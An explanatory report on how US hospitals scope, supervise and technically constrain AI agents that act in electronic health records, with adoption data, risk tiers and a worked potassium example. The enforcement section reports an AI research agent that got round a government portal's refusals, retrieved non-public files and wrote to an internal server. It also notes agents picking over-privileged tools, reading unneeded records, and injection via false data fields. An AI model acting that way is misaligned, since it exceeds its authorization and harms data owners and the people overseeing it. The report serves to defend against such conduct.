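# AI agents in hospitals: limits on what they may do, human responsibility for decisions, and the state of the data

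## What AI agents do in hospitals and why they need limits

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans several steps and uses other software to carry them out. In a hospital, that other software is mostly the electronic health record (EHR), the main system for patient notes, results, medications and orders. An agent connected to the EHR can look up a blood test, draft an order, renew a prescription or book a visit. Agents differ from the prediction and warning software that hospitals have used for decades because they can act themselves instead of relying on a person to read a warning and respond.

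Agents have a lot of data to use because American hospitals finished moving to electronic health records (EHRs) years ago. Fewer than 10% had a basic EHR in 2008 and 99% had one by 2018, according to TechTarget's *ONC issues final data brief on EHR adoption, highlights market consolidation*. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office for health software, regards the job as done, and its *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* is its last formal report on the subject. By 2024 three developers supplied four in five hospitals, and one of them, Epic, supplied half. These companies therefore have a lot of influence over what an agent can access.

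### What counts as an agent

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US body of health systems and companies that publishes voluntary guidance, usefully distinguishes agents from other software in *Agentic AI*, its framework for testing agents. The framework covers software that works through several steps with tools, keeps a memory of the task, connects to the EHR, retrieves data from clinical or administrative systems, or recommends or carries out actions. It also covers groups of agents that work together. It excludes static predictive models, passive dashboards, ordinary document search, basic chatbots that do not act on external systems, and summaries that a model writes in one go without using tools.

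A sepsis score, for example, only turns vital signs and laboratory results into an estimate of risk. A basic chatbot answers questions without changing any other system. A one-shot summary covers only the text supplied. If that text omits last month's kidney test, the summary will too, whereas an agent can detect the gap and query the laboratory system.

Under CHAI's list, software can be an agent without changing anything. For example, software that searches several systems before a visit and suggests what to discuss is an agent even if it cannot enter an order. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*. They counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: steps whose results influence later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory across steps, or several modules with delegated roles. They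 classified systems by their overall design, not by the capability of the underlying model, so the same language model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

Some widely used tools fall just short of being agents. Epic sells one that drafts appeal letters when an insurer refuses to pay, and about 1,000 hospitals use it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. A tool that writes these letters becomes an agent if it also finds the refusal, collects the supporting notes and files the appeal.

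None of these definitions includes human supervision. In a review of clinical agents published in November, Ardic (2026) treats oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a built-in capability of agents, so someone has to add it.

### A prescription renewal, step by step

Take a patient who has nearly run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, and asks the clinic for more through its online portal. An agent might handle the request like this:

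1. **Reads.** It opens the message and matches it to a patient and a prescription.
2. **Reads.** It looks in the chart for the current dose, allergies, recent blood pressures, the date of the last visit, and the kidney and potassium tests that this kind of medicine calls for.
3. **Reads.** It requests records from outside the clinic, such as a cardiologist's notes or the pharmacy's list of what the patient has collected.
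4. **Recommends.** It compares all this with the clinic's renewal rule and proposes an answer: renew for 90 days, say, or see the patient first.
5. **Acts.** It enters an unsigned order in the EHR.
6. **Acts.** It sends the prescription to the pharmacy.
7. **Acts.** It tells the patient, and books a blood test if one is due.

The reading requires only read access, which is permission to view information. Entering the order and everything after it require write access, which is permission to change a record or send an order. An unsigned order is hard to classify because entering it changes the record, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until somebody signs.

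The request for outside records typically uses FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health records between systems. Unlike a scanned fax, a FHIR reply has labelled fields (drug, dose, date) that software can use directly. FHIR standardizes the format of the data, but a dose listed in the record may still be out of date.

A clinic can put a person at different points in this sequence. Under prior review, a doctor approves the order before the prescription goes out. Under retrospective review, a person checks the prescription after it goes out, either every time or for a sample of cases. Prior review can stop a wrong dose from reaching the patient, while a later check can only shorten the time the patient spends taking it. Under escalation, the agent stops and hands the case to a person when a rule the clinic set in advance requires it, for instance when potassium is above a limit or the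 patient mentions fainting. How much checking a renewal needs is already in dispute in Utah, where a pilot project lets software renew prescriptions and physician associations object to the loss of human oversight.

Suppose that a cardiologist at another hospital halved this patient's dose two weeks ago, and that the change never reached the clinic's chart. The agent reads the old dose, finds normal test results, applies the rule correctly and renews the wrong amount, even though no software has malfunctioned. This situation is plausible. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 survey of more than 8,000 family physicians. Only 13% said that medication information from outside often arrived automatically, was easy to find and was easy to reconcile with their own records. Another 32% said this was sometimes the case.

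### Where hospitals use agents in 2026

Scheduling is one of the simplest uses. CHAI describes voice agents that take a call, work out what kind of visit the patient needs and book it under the clinic's rules. Scheduling still carries clinical risk, since a caller who asks for "the next free appointment" for chest pain needs to speak to a person right away. CHAI therefore asks for clear triggers for escalating urgent calls. It also asks for reliable checks of the caller's identity and speech recognition that works across accents.

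Agents that prepare for visits gather a patient's information from several systems and summarize what has changed since the last visit. The main difficulty is handling conflicting entries, such as when two medication lists disagree. The agent then has to work out which list is newer and cite each source so that the clinician can check. Related agents gather the same kind of information during a visit and recommend a next step. This makes them a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient.

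Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, uses an agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart stenting procedure, give them instructions and answer their questions, which nurses used to do. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the unit's director credits Sofiya with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. But Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, told the New York City Council that nurses have to recheck the calls, which would reduce the saving.

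Prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment, attracts developers because it is slow and much of it is copying facts between systems. Putting the form inside the EHR has not solved the problem. In data presented by Patel and colleagues, between 61% and 63% of family physicians described the effort as substantial, whether or not they could complete requests within the EHR. An agent could collect the evidence, fill in the request and submit it. Developers also commonly target replies to patients' messages and visit notes, though for both the software may only draft text for a clinician to correct.

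The evidence that agents help in routine care is thin. Ardic found that it still consists largely of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation, which follows an agent's use in ordinary clinical practice. Xu and colleagues had screened 1,106 records, kept 223 studies and also found that most research uses benchmarks and controlled settings. Their search ended in October 2025, and the field moves quickly, so their finding would be dated on its own. Ardic's review, a year later, suggests that clinical studies have still not caught up with the technology.

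Simpler tools with far more users have a similar gap. Scientific American reports that studies of AI that listens to a visit and writes the note have found time savings ranging from negligible to 22 minutes a day. Most of that research covers short-term effects on clinicians, according to a study quoted in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*, and effects on patients remain largely unmeasured. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* describes a report in which ARISE, a group led from Stanford and Harvard that evaluates health AI, calls the industry's tools "poorly evaluated."

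### What the federal figures count

The best national numbers come from an annual American Hospital Association survey that ONC helps fund and analyze. The survey separates predictive AI, which estimates the likelihood of an event such as a readmission, from generative AI, which produces new text or images. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the government's own data brief, covers predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers generative AI in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, October 2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2025.

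| Share of non-federal acute care hospitals using | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI within the EHR | 66% | 71% | 57% |
| Generative AI within the EHR | no figure | 31.5% | 61% |
| Predictive AI, within the EHR or outside it | no figure | no figure | 69% |
| Generative AI, within the EHR or outside it | no figure | no figure | 77% |
| Any AI | no figure | no figure | 81% |

The apparent fall in predictive AI from 71% to 57% is probably due to a change in the questionnaire. The earlier surveys covered models "embedded in or launched by" the EHR. The 2025 form split the question into AI integrated with the EHR and AI outside it, so a model that staff launch from the EHR but that runs elsewhere may have been counted as outside it. Chang and colleagues also excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 analysis included them.

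Generative AI spread very quickly in hospitals. The share using it within the EHR nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61%. Richwine and colleagues write that the 77% is more than double the 2024 rate, but the 77% also includes tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 rate did not. About half of hospitals responded in each year, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest.

Adoption is also uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI within the EHR, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. In 2025, belonging to a multi-hospital system and using Epic's software were still the strongest predictors of adoption. Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 79% evaluated at least some of it after deployment.

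These figures do not count agents, because the 2025 form has no category for them, and the number of hospitals that let software act on a record is not yet known. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used AI to write notes of visits, 53% for scheduling, 42% for portal messages and 30% for prior authorizations, but these uses do not necessarily involve agents. The form's example of scheduling is predicting missed appointments, which is a risk score, and a hospital that "generates" prior authorizations with AI may mean a draft or a finished submission. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions on AI in its 2026 survey, so newer adoption figures should follow.

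### From warning to action

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was hearing the ambulance report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and judged that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Scientific American presents the story as one about nurses' judgment, but it also shows how much an older system depended on people to turn its output into treatment.

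An agent with write access could have placed the fluid order as soon as the flag appeared. A nurse would still have had to hang the bag, so Hart might have caught it anyway. But when an agent renews a prescription or submits an insurance form, there may be nobody at the bedside to object.

A hospital also can't simply approve an agent's whole procedure in advance, as it might a protocol. CHAI notes that there is often no single correct workflow to compare an agent with, because it chooses its steps as it goes. The use is narrower and easier to monitor when people can specify the workflow fully in advance. Renewing a lisinopril prescription comes close to that, unlike an open request to "manage this patient's blood pressure."

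Hospitals therefore combine three controls. They set a scope, a written list of the tasks, patients, data and actions an agent is allowed and those it is not. A scope for the renewal agent might permit unchanged doses for adults with a recent visit and rule out opioids. Hospitals also keep a human decision in the process, so that a named person is responsible for what the agent does. Finally, they reconcile scattered and outdated records before an agent relies on them. CHAI's general practices for health care agents include all three controls, under the headings of scoping, guardrails on access with human verification, and reconciliation of data from several sources.

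The controls catch different failures, so a hospital cannot freely substitute one for another. A narrow scope would have kept the renewal agent away from opioids, and a careful doctor might have caught a misapplied rule. Neither control would probably have caught the cardiologist's change, because the agent and the doctor were using the same outdated medication list.

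## Choosing which tasks and actions to give an agent

A hospital needs to define an agent's scope at the level of single actions. "Let the agent handle lab results" could cover reading a number, paging a doctor and stopping a medicine, and the hospital will probably want a different rule for each. It therefore has to split the workflow into actions, rate the risks of each, and decide whether the agent may do it alone, needs a person's approval, or may not do it at all.

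### From a workflow to a list of permissions

The first step is to decide what problem the agent is supposed to solve. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that the health system learned this "the hard way" by pursuing ideas that sounded interesting before it had fully defined the problem. A voluntary framework for clinical agents, released on October 13 by the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' organization, starts with the same step. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians first identify the task, the patients and the setting. They then weigh the evidence that the AI can do the task and what happens if it fails, before deciding what it may do and who is responsible for the results.

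Staff then write down every action in the workflow, with one verb for each. "Renew the prescription" is too coarse, because it hides the difference between entering an unsigned order and sending it to the pharmacy. They rate each action for severity, reversibility and time pressure. (The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, has its own two-axis view of risk.)

Severity is the worst harm that could plausibly follow if the agent gets the action wrong. A wrong appointment time wastes a morning, while a wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

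Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action before it does harm. It depends on both whether the software can undo the action and how soon someone would notice the mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of a governance handbook for academic medical centers, treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the key safety variable. When an agent sends an insurer a mistaken request, the error is in the insurer's system before anyone at the hospital looks at it. A clinic can correct a mistaken message to a patient, but the patient may already have acted on it.

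Time pressure, meaning how much the patient loses by waiting, can favor both speed and caution. An urgent result should reach a doctor immediately, which is a reason to let the agent send the alert by itself. But urgent treatment leaves little time to catch a mistake. A professor of medicine interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) thought that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where mistakes can be corrected at follow-up, but that the same rate would be unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

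It is safer to look at the worst of the three ratings first. Adding them into one score would be a mistake, because a low rating for urgency could offset an error that is both lethal and permanent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sets three conditions for checking an agent's action only afterward: people can readily reverse the action, there are too many such actions to approve one by one, and the hospital can reliably detect unusual ones before they cause harm. Its table of permissions requires a person's approval every time an agent changes the medication list or places a clinical order. Approval is optional for routing a message to a clinical queue or submitting a low-risk prior authorization.

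*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes similar limits for kidney care. An agent could watch laboratory values, spot missing tests and draft notes automatically, but a clinician would have to confirm any change of medication or referral to a kidney specialist. For decisions such as starting or stopping drugs that suppress the immune system, the agent could only supply information, and clinicians would decide. In practice, the difference between "needs approval" and "forbidden" is often whether the agent or the clinician writes the order. This matters because a doctor can approve a ready-made order with one click, without the thought needed to write one.

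The scope also has to deal with actions that nobody thought to list. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an inbox agent permitted to route messages. While routing one, it infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. The simplest protection is to forbid anything not on the list and to enforce this through the agent's account permissions. Utah's prescribing pilots, for instance, use a restricted list of drugs. The best practice guide for agents that CHAI (2026) released in July would apply the same principle to patient consent. A record of what the patient agreed to would travel with the data, and any agent that later received the data would have to decline work the patient had not agreed to.

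### Four tiers of risk

Xu and colleagues offer a ready-made scale for severity in their survey of health care agents. It has four tiers, which depend on how severe and how direct the harm from an error would be:

- **R0, administrative and operational.** Errors mainly disrupt work or breach privacy or billing rules. An agent might put the wrong code on a bill.
- **R1, information for patients.** Errors may mislead patients without directly driving a clinical decision. An agent might give the wrong fasting instructions before a colonoscopy, so that the clinic has to postpone it.
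- **R2, clinical decision support.** Errors may influence diagnosis or treatment. An agent might misread a kidney test and recommend too much lisinopril. This is still R2 if a doctor signs the order, since the doctor may miss the error too.
- **R3, direct or time-critical action.** Errors may cause immediate harm. An agent with write access might have ordered the intravenous fluids that Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada, refused to start.

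Xu and colleagues present the tiers as a practical way to organize oversight, with no regulatory standing. They pair the tiers with four levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent only makes suggestions. At the second, it produces drafts for sign-off. At the third, it acts through "gates" such as rule checks and authorization for sensitive steps, and at the fourth, it completes whole tasks alone. None of the systems they reviewed was at the fourth level.

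Xu and colleagues suggest minimum controls for acting through gates only for R1 to R3 work. Yet they list hospital administration, which is R0 work, as typically operating at that level of autonomy. Their table therefore gives no minimum controls for a hospital that wants an agent to move appointments by itself.

The tiers are harder to apply to scheduling calls. Xu and colleagues assign the tier by the highest plausible harm in the intended workflow. Booking an appointment is an administrative task, which would suggest R0, but giving a caller with chest pain the next free slot could delay treatment for a heart attack. That is an R3 harm, so the scheduling agent belongs in R3. Because anyone who phones a clinic might mention chest pain, the rule puts practically every phone agent in the top tier. A hospital that applied R3 controls to each booking would need staff to authorize routine check-ups.

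Rating the actions separately solves most of this problem. Booking can stay in R0 and run automatically. Recognizing an emergency is an R3 task, and the scope should allow the agent only to stop booking and pass the call to a person. CHAI treats this kind of escalation as unconditional and exempt from optimization. The exemption matters because a clinic may judge a phone agent by the share of calls it completes without staff, and tuning the agent to raise that share could also make it transfer fewer emergencies.

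The remaining difficulty is recognizing an emergency, since some people having a heart attack will tell the clinic they have indigestion. One member of CHAI's working group said that in voice scheduling every phone call is an edge case. A hospital should therefore test the agent's handling of emergencies to the R3 standard, even if nearly all of its calls are R0.

### A worked example: high potassium

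Suppose the patient taking lisinopril has a blood test on a Friday afternoon, and the potassium comes back at 5.9 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L). The usual upper limit is about 5, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and the patient also takes a potassium supplement that another doctor prescribed years ago. But the clinic doesn't yet know whether the result is real, because red blood cells can burst in the sample tube and release potassium, making the reading falsely high.

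A clinic might split the follow-up into eight actions:

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the result, earlier results, kidney tests and medication list | Automatic | Reading changes nothing in the record |
| Page the on-call doctor with a summary | Automatic, and the agent may not skip it | Delay could be fatal, while a false alarm costs a few minutes |
| Order a repeat blood test | Needs approval | The test does little harm, but the doctor may want the patient in an emergency department instead |
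| Book the repeat test after a doctor orders it | Automatic | Staff can easily move or cancel a booking |
| Message the patient about the result | Needs approval | False reassurance could keep the patient at home, and a correction may come too late |
| Pause lisinopril | Needs approval | This changes treatment, and blood pressure may rise |
| Renew the potassium supplement | Forbidden while potassium is above 5.5 mEq/L | More potassium could make a dangerous level worse |
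| Mark the result as dealt with | Forbidden | The case would disappear from the doctor's list, so nobody might notice an error |

The ban on the supplement follows a proposal by Thongprayoon and colleagues. They point out that a language model may correctly identify high potassium and still recommend the wrong treatment. They therefore want ordinary code, which the model cannot override, to block potassium prescriptions when the patient's level is above 5.5 mEq/L. This rule works only if there is a recent potassium result on file, so the clinic should also block the renewal when there is none.

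The row for the repeat test is the most debatable. A repeat test costs little and almost never hurts anyone, so a clinic could reasonably let the agent order one automatically when a result is mildly raised. Thongprayoon and colleagues list additional tests among the actions that a clinician confirms, but they accept that thresholds may vary with the setting, the institution and the maturity of the system.

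Three of the eight actions need a doctor's approval. A request made on a Friday evening could wait until Monday unless the scope also specifies who answers the page, who takes over if that person doesn't respond, and how soon. Without those details, requiring approval could be more dangerous than letting the agent order the repeat test.

### When a fixed routine is enough

Most of the potassium workflow doesn't need an agent. An ordinary rule can page a doctor whenever a result exceeds a limit, and another can offer the patient a laboratory slot once the order is placed. A language model is mainly useful for the summary and the draft message, where the relevant facts are scattered through notes.

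CHAI warns more generally in its July guide that many workflows are better served by "skills", which are fixed, validated routines that always give the same output for the same input. Adding autonomy that a workflow doesn't need creates cost and unnecessary agents. Eight of the nine organizations that led the working group are companies, and several sell software to health care providers. The warning seems more credible because some of these companies would presumably profit from selling more agents.

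Xu and colleagues similarly cite industry guidance to start with the simplest design that works. Each extra step an agent takes adds delay, computing cost and another point where an error can enter and spread. They conclude that structured workflows are often enough for predictable tasks. An agent makes more sense when the right next step depends on what the last one found, for example when a summary reveals a second medication list that contradicts the first.

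Hospitals also have to find the agents they already have. CHAI reports that one health system found agents in its approved low-code tools, which let staff build software with little programming. There were roughly three times as many of these agents as uses that had cleared formal review, so the scope of most of them had apparently not been reviewed.

CHAI suggests deciding what to measure by asking clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the same task. It also suggests asking what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't, such as silently carrying on when it should have paused. Both questions also help set the agent's scope. In the potassium case, a nurse who couldn't reach the on-call doctor would keep trying or find someone else, but an agent might record the page as sent and finish the task. The clinic could prevent this by counting the alert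 as complete only when a person acknowledges it.

### What hospitals allow and refuse

Health systems that use agents have mostly kept them out of clinical decisions. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, told Becker's that AI there can strongly recommend a treatment and prebuild the order, but a clinician must click "accept" (*Kill switches, guardrails*, 2026). UCHealth uses agents for administrative documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, and gives them no access to ordering. An agent can start in a shadow-like mode and gain autonomy once it has proven accurate. Zane attributes the limit to regulation, liability and culture, and says the models could already do more. If he is right, UCHealth could expand what agents do considerably without better technology.

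Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut requires a person in the process for all clinical decision and diagnostic support. In operations and administration, it starts with extensive human checks, then allows a model that performs above a set benchmark to act alone, with periodic audits. One of its agents answers, classifies and closes IT help desk requests.

Other leaders in the same report are more cautious. Kathy Azeez-Narain, chief digital officer of Hoag, a two-hospital system in California, had not deployed any agents and doubted that the oversight agents need is widely in place. Joy Oh of Christ Hospital Health Network in Cincinnati was hesitant to use agents until the network had an audit framework, a method for choosing projects and a trained workforce. Omkar Kulkarni of Children's Hospital Los Angeles considered internal administrative agents the easiest place to start.

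In October, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere were still ruling out some uses of AI. Mass General Brigham was already cautious in March about using AI in patients' access to care. It saw potential for AI in referrals but was moving slowly, partly to make sure that triage contained no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

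These are executives' accounts of their own policies, and staff may not always follow them. But Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found much the same pattern in a more systematic study. Between August and December 2025, they interviewed 20 developers, clinicians, and people who install AI in clinics, all in the United States. They recruited participants partly through referrals from earlier ones, and interviewed each by video for about 45 to 60 minutes. They analyzed the transcripts with grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance.

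Nearly every participant said current systems need continuing human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". Participants thought agents worked best in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorization. They also described clinical tools that save time but leave the decision to a person. One such tool, which helps program deep brain stimulators, cuts the clinician's time from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Participants thought autonomous diagnosis, complex, multi-step clinical reasoning and real-time intervention in acute care were beyond what current systems can do.

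The sample limits what the study can establish about bedside practice. Only two of the 20 participants, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, are listed as clinical end users, though several others were physicians or medical trainees working on AI. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also conclude that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical care, but this now needs qualifying because Utah has since let software renew prescriptions. The FDA had already cleared UpDoc, a program that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Clinicians set UpDoc's targets and limits, and the program may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Both exceptions are narrow, but UpDoc shows that a clinician can approve limits in advance instead of approving every dose.

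Participants may also have underestimated the risks of administrative work. One said that startups favor billing and prior authorization because these uses generally don't involve patient safety. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* rates the risk of an autonomous prior authorization agent as substantial, because the agent interprets clinical data and submits a request without a clinician reviewing the case. If the agent leaves out the test result that justifies a cancer drug, the insurer may refuse to pay and the patient may start treatment late. A hospital that classifies such requests as R0 because they are administrative could miss this risk.

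### The case for a wider scope

Caution about giving tasks to agents also has drawbacks. Persistent staff shortages burn out clinicians and delay care, as Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes, and an aging population needs more care. Doug King, chief digital and innovation officer at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, called technology "one of the only levers we have to pull", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

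Prior review also takes up clinicians' already scarce time. Thongprayoon and colleagues warn that tools may increase workload if clinicians must interpret the output, decide the next step and carry it out themselves. They argue that the main problem in chronic kidney disease is carrying out well-established care reliably over many years. An agent that could order overdue tests might prevent more harm there than one that only adds reminders to a doctor's inbox.

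There is some evidence that letting agents act helps. The AMA reports that an agent that phoned patients about their colonoscopies reduced no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. Because the agent only did outreach and scheduling, this result supports giving agents more administrative work but is little evidence on whether they should treat patients. Dadlani, a speaker quoted by the AMA, said that health care technology creates value when it acts, and that this is also where the risk is highest.

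Some AI systems may already diagnose better than the doctors who would supervise them. In the Hindustan Times, Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician in India, cites a 2026 study of an autonomous system called MIRA. MIRA reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy on 311 cases with simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. But better diagnosis doesn't guarantee better treatment. Gupta also cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

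Access to care is the argument that I find hardest to settle.

Gupta hopes that AI can extend primary care to places with few specialists, but warns India against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. Clinics with the fewest staff have the most to gain from an agent that works alone, but they also have the fewest people to notice its mistakes. Gupta proposes automating low-risk administration first and adding clinical tasks only after testing and audits on local patients.

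The case for narrow agents is that hospitals can get much of the benefit while keeping human approval. At Northwestern, AI drafts X-ray reports and a radiologist checks each one. Samir Abboud, its chief of emergency radiology, told Mint that this takes about 45 seconds, whereas writing a report used to take at least 75. There is also little direct evidence for giving agents wider authority. Xu and colleagues classed only six of the studies they reviewed as pilot deployments and six as prospective.

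The Trump administration is nonetheless working on a regulatory pathway for independent AI physicians, according to *Physicians react to White House AI push* from Becker's Physician Leadership. A hospital that wants to widen an agent's scope can start with something much smaller, such as the repeat potassium test. It could have the agent propose the test for several months, compare its proposals with what doctors ordered, and then let it order the test on its own for mildly raised results. The doctor would still decide whether to pause lisinopril, because success at ordering blood tests is not evidence that the agent can safely change treatment.

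## Enforcing the limits through accounts, permissions and logs

A written scope cannot stop an agent from exceeding it. The clinic in the potassium example forbids its agent to mark a result as dealt with, but if the agent's account can close results in the EHR, the agent may eventually close one. The hospital has to turn each rule into a software setting that the agent can't change.

### Why instructions are not enough

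Putting the scope in the prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with a task, helps only partly. *Accessed, never disclosed* (November 2026), a study of how medical agents read patient records, found that such instructions reduced unnecessary reading but did not end it. Screening each request before it ran could reduce it further. A fixed rule based on the type of task screened requests as well as a second AI model did, provided the type of task was clear in advance. Checking the agent's answers would not reveal the problem, because an agent can read a psychiatric note it has no use for and then leave it out of the summary.

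Agents also often choose a highly privileged tool when a less privileged one would do, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). In its programming example, one common kind of access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the user can open. The hospital equivalent would be an agent that summarizes cardiology notes but can also edit every chart the cardiologist can open.

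An agent may also find a way around a refusal. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from June in which a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, kept refusing requests from an OpenAI research agent that was studying spending on medicines. Without being told to break in, the agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency, wrote records to an internal server. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. Blocking one route is therefore of limited use if the agent's account or network connection leaves another open.

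### Accounts and permissions

Each agent needs its own account. If a renewal agent works under a doctor's login, it has all the doctor's permissions, including prescribing opioids, and the EHR records the doctor as the author of its actions. This seems to be common. Brinsa reports that in a survey for Imprivata, which sells access management software, 35% of US health care organizations ran agents in clinical workflows under identities delegated by clinicians. Another 46% mixed these with service accounts, which belong to software, and 16% used only service accounts.

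People can delegate tasks to an AI agent responsibly, since a system can record both the agent and the person it acts for. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government guide, recommends logs that link each request to specific users, agents and organizations.

The account should then get only the permissions its task requires, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides this into five levels, which might look like this for the renewal agent:

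| Level | What the hospital limits | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | Chart search, draft renewal and patient message, with no tool for closing results |
| Step | Whether the current step needs the tool | The draft tool opens only after the agent has read the kidney and potassium tests |
| Details | The patient, drug, dose or recipient in a request | This patient, at the existing dose, with no opioids |
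| Data | How much information reaches the model | Medicines, allergies and relevant tests, without psychotherapy notes |
| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | The agent that books the blood test cannot read the chart |

EHRs can already enforce many of these limits through SMART on FHIR, an authorization framework that can restrict an agent to certain types of record, for certain patients, during a set session. It also grants read and write access separately, so an agent that prepares prior authorizations can read diagnoses without being able to change the medication list. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that many vendors request broad access during installation because it simplifies their work, and advises hospitals to negotiate for the minimum. Otherwise, installers could accept the vendor's default access even after a committee has carefully set narrower limits.

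The restriction has to apply before the agent retrieves a record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes a patient's cardiology history through an EHR connection that exposes far more. Filtering the summary would be too late, because the model would already have read the rest.

Permissions can also expire when a task ends. Employers usually assign permissions by role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can determine the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But the software may misread the task, and *Authorization Architectures*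 notes that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for broader access than anyone intended.

Tight permissions can also harm patient care. A filter that showed the agent only the clinic's own prescriptions would have hidden the potassium supplement that another doctor prescribed years ago, and the agent would have missed a likely cause of the high result. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring the wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users that a control causes, as well as the attacks it prevents.

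Permissions that look harmless individually can create risks when combined. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. In a clinic, if one agent may label a request "routine" and another automatically renews routine requests, together they could renew a prescription that neither could renew alone.

Permissions also don't verify that data are true. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested a health care workflow that divided report writing among agents with explicit permissions. This design made two kinds of attack less successful for every model, but attackers could still manipulate the diagnosis as successfully as before by putting false entries in data fields.

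### A medication change, step by step

Take the agent's proposal to pause lisinopril in the high-potassium case, which needs a doctor's approval. A well-designed system would handle it like this:

1. The agent calls the tool for proposing medication changes. Its request names the agent, the patient, the existing order, the proposed change and the task.
2. A separate program tests the request against the hospital's rules. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) illustrates such a test with a nurse who wants to read an assigned patient's record. The rule requires a verified login and a treatment relationship, and if either is missing and no other rule permits the request, the program denies it. For the agent, the program might check that its account is active, that the patient matches the task and that the scope includes this kind of change. It then allows a draft only.
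3. The EHR holds the draft outside the active medication list, so the pharmacy never receives it. *MCP Guardrail Patterns for Healthcare AI* describes a demonstration server that returns an error if an agent tries to write clinical data without human review.
4. The on-call doctor logs in, sees the draft beside the test results and medication list, and then edits, rejects or attests to it. An attestation is a logged statement by an identified person that they have checked an output and take responsibility for it. The agent's account must have no permission to attest. The attestation should also cover only the version on the doctor's screen, so that any later change by the agent requires a new one.
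5. The software checks whether the order has changed since the agent read it. If another doctor has already stopped lisinopril, it returns the draft. Otherwise it writes the change to the record and marks it as proposed by the agent and approved by the doctor.
6. The software completes the log entry, which it has been building since the first step. It would have logged a refusal too.

The fourth step shows that someone using the doctor's login approved a particular draft, but not how carefully they read it or how many errors such reviews catch.

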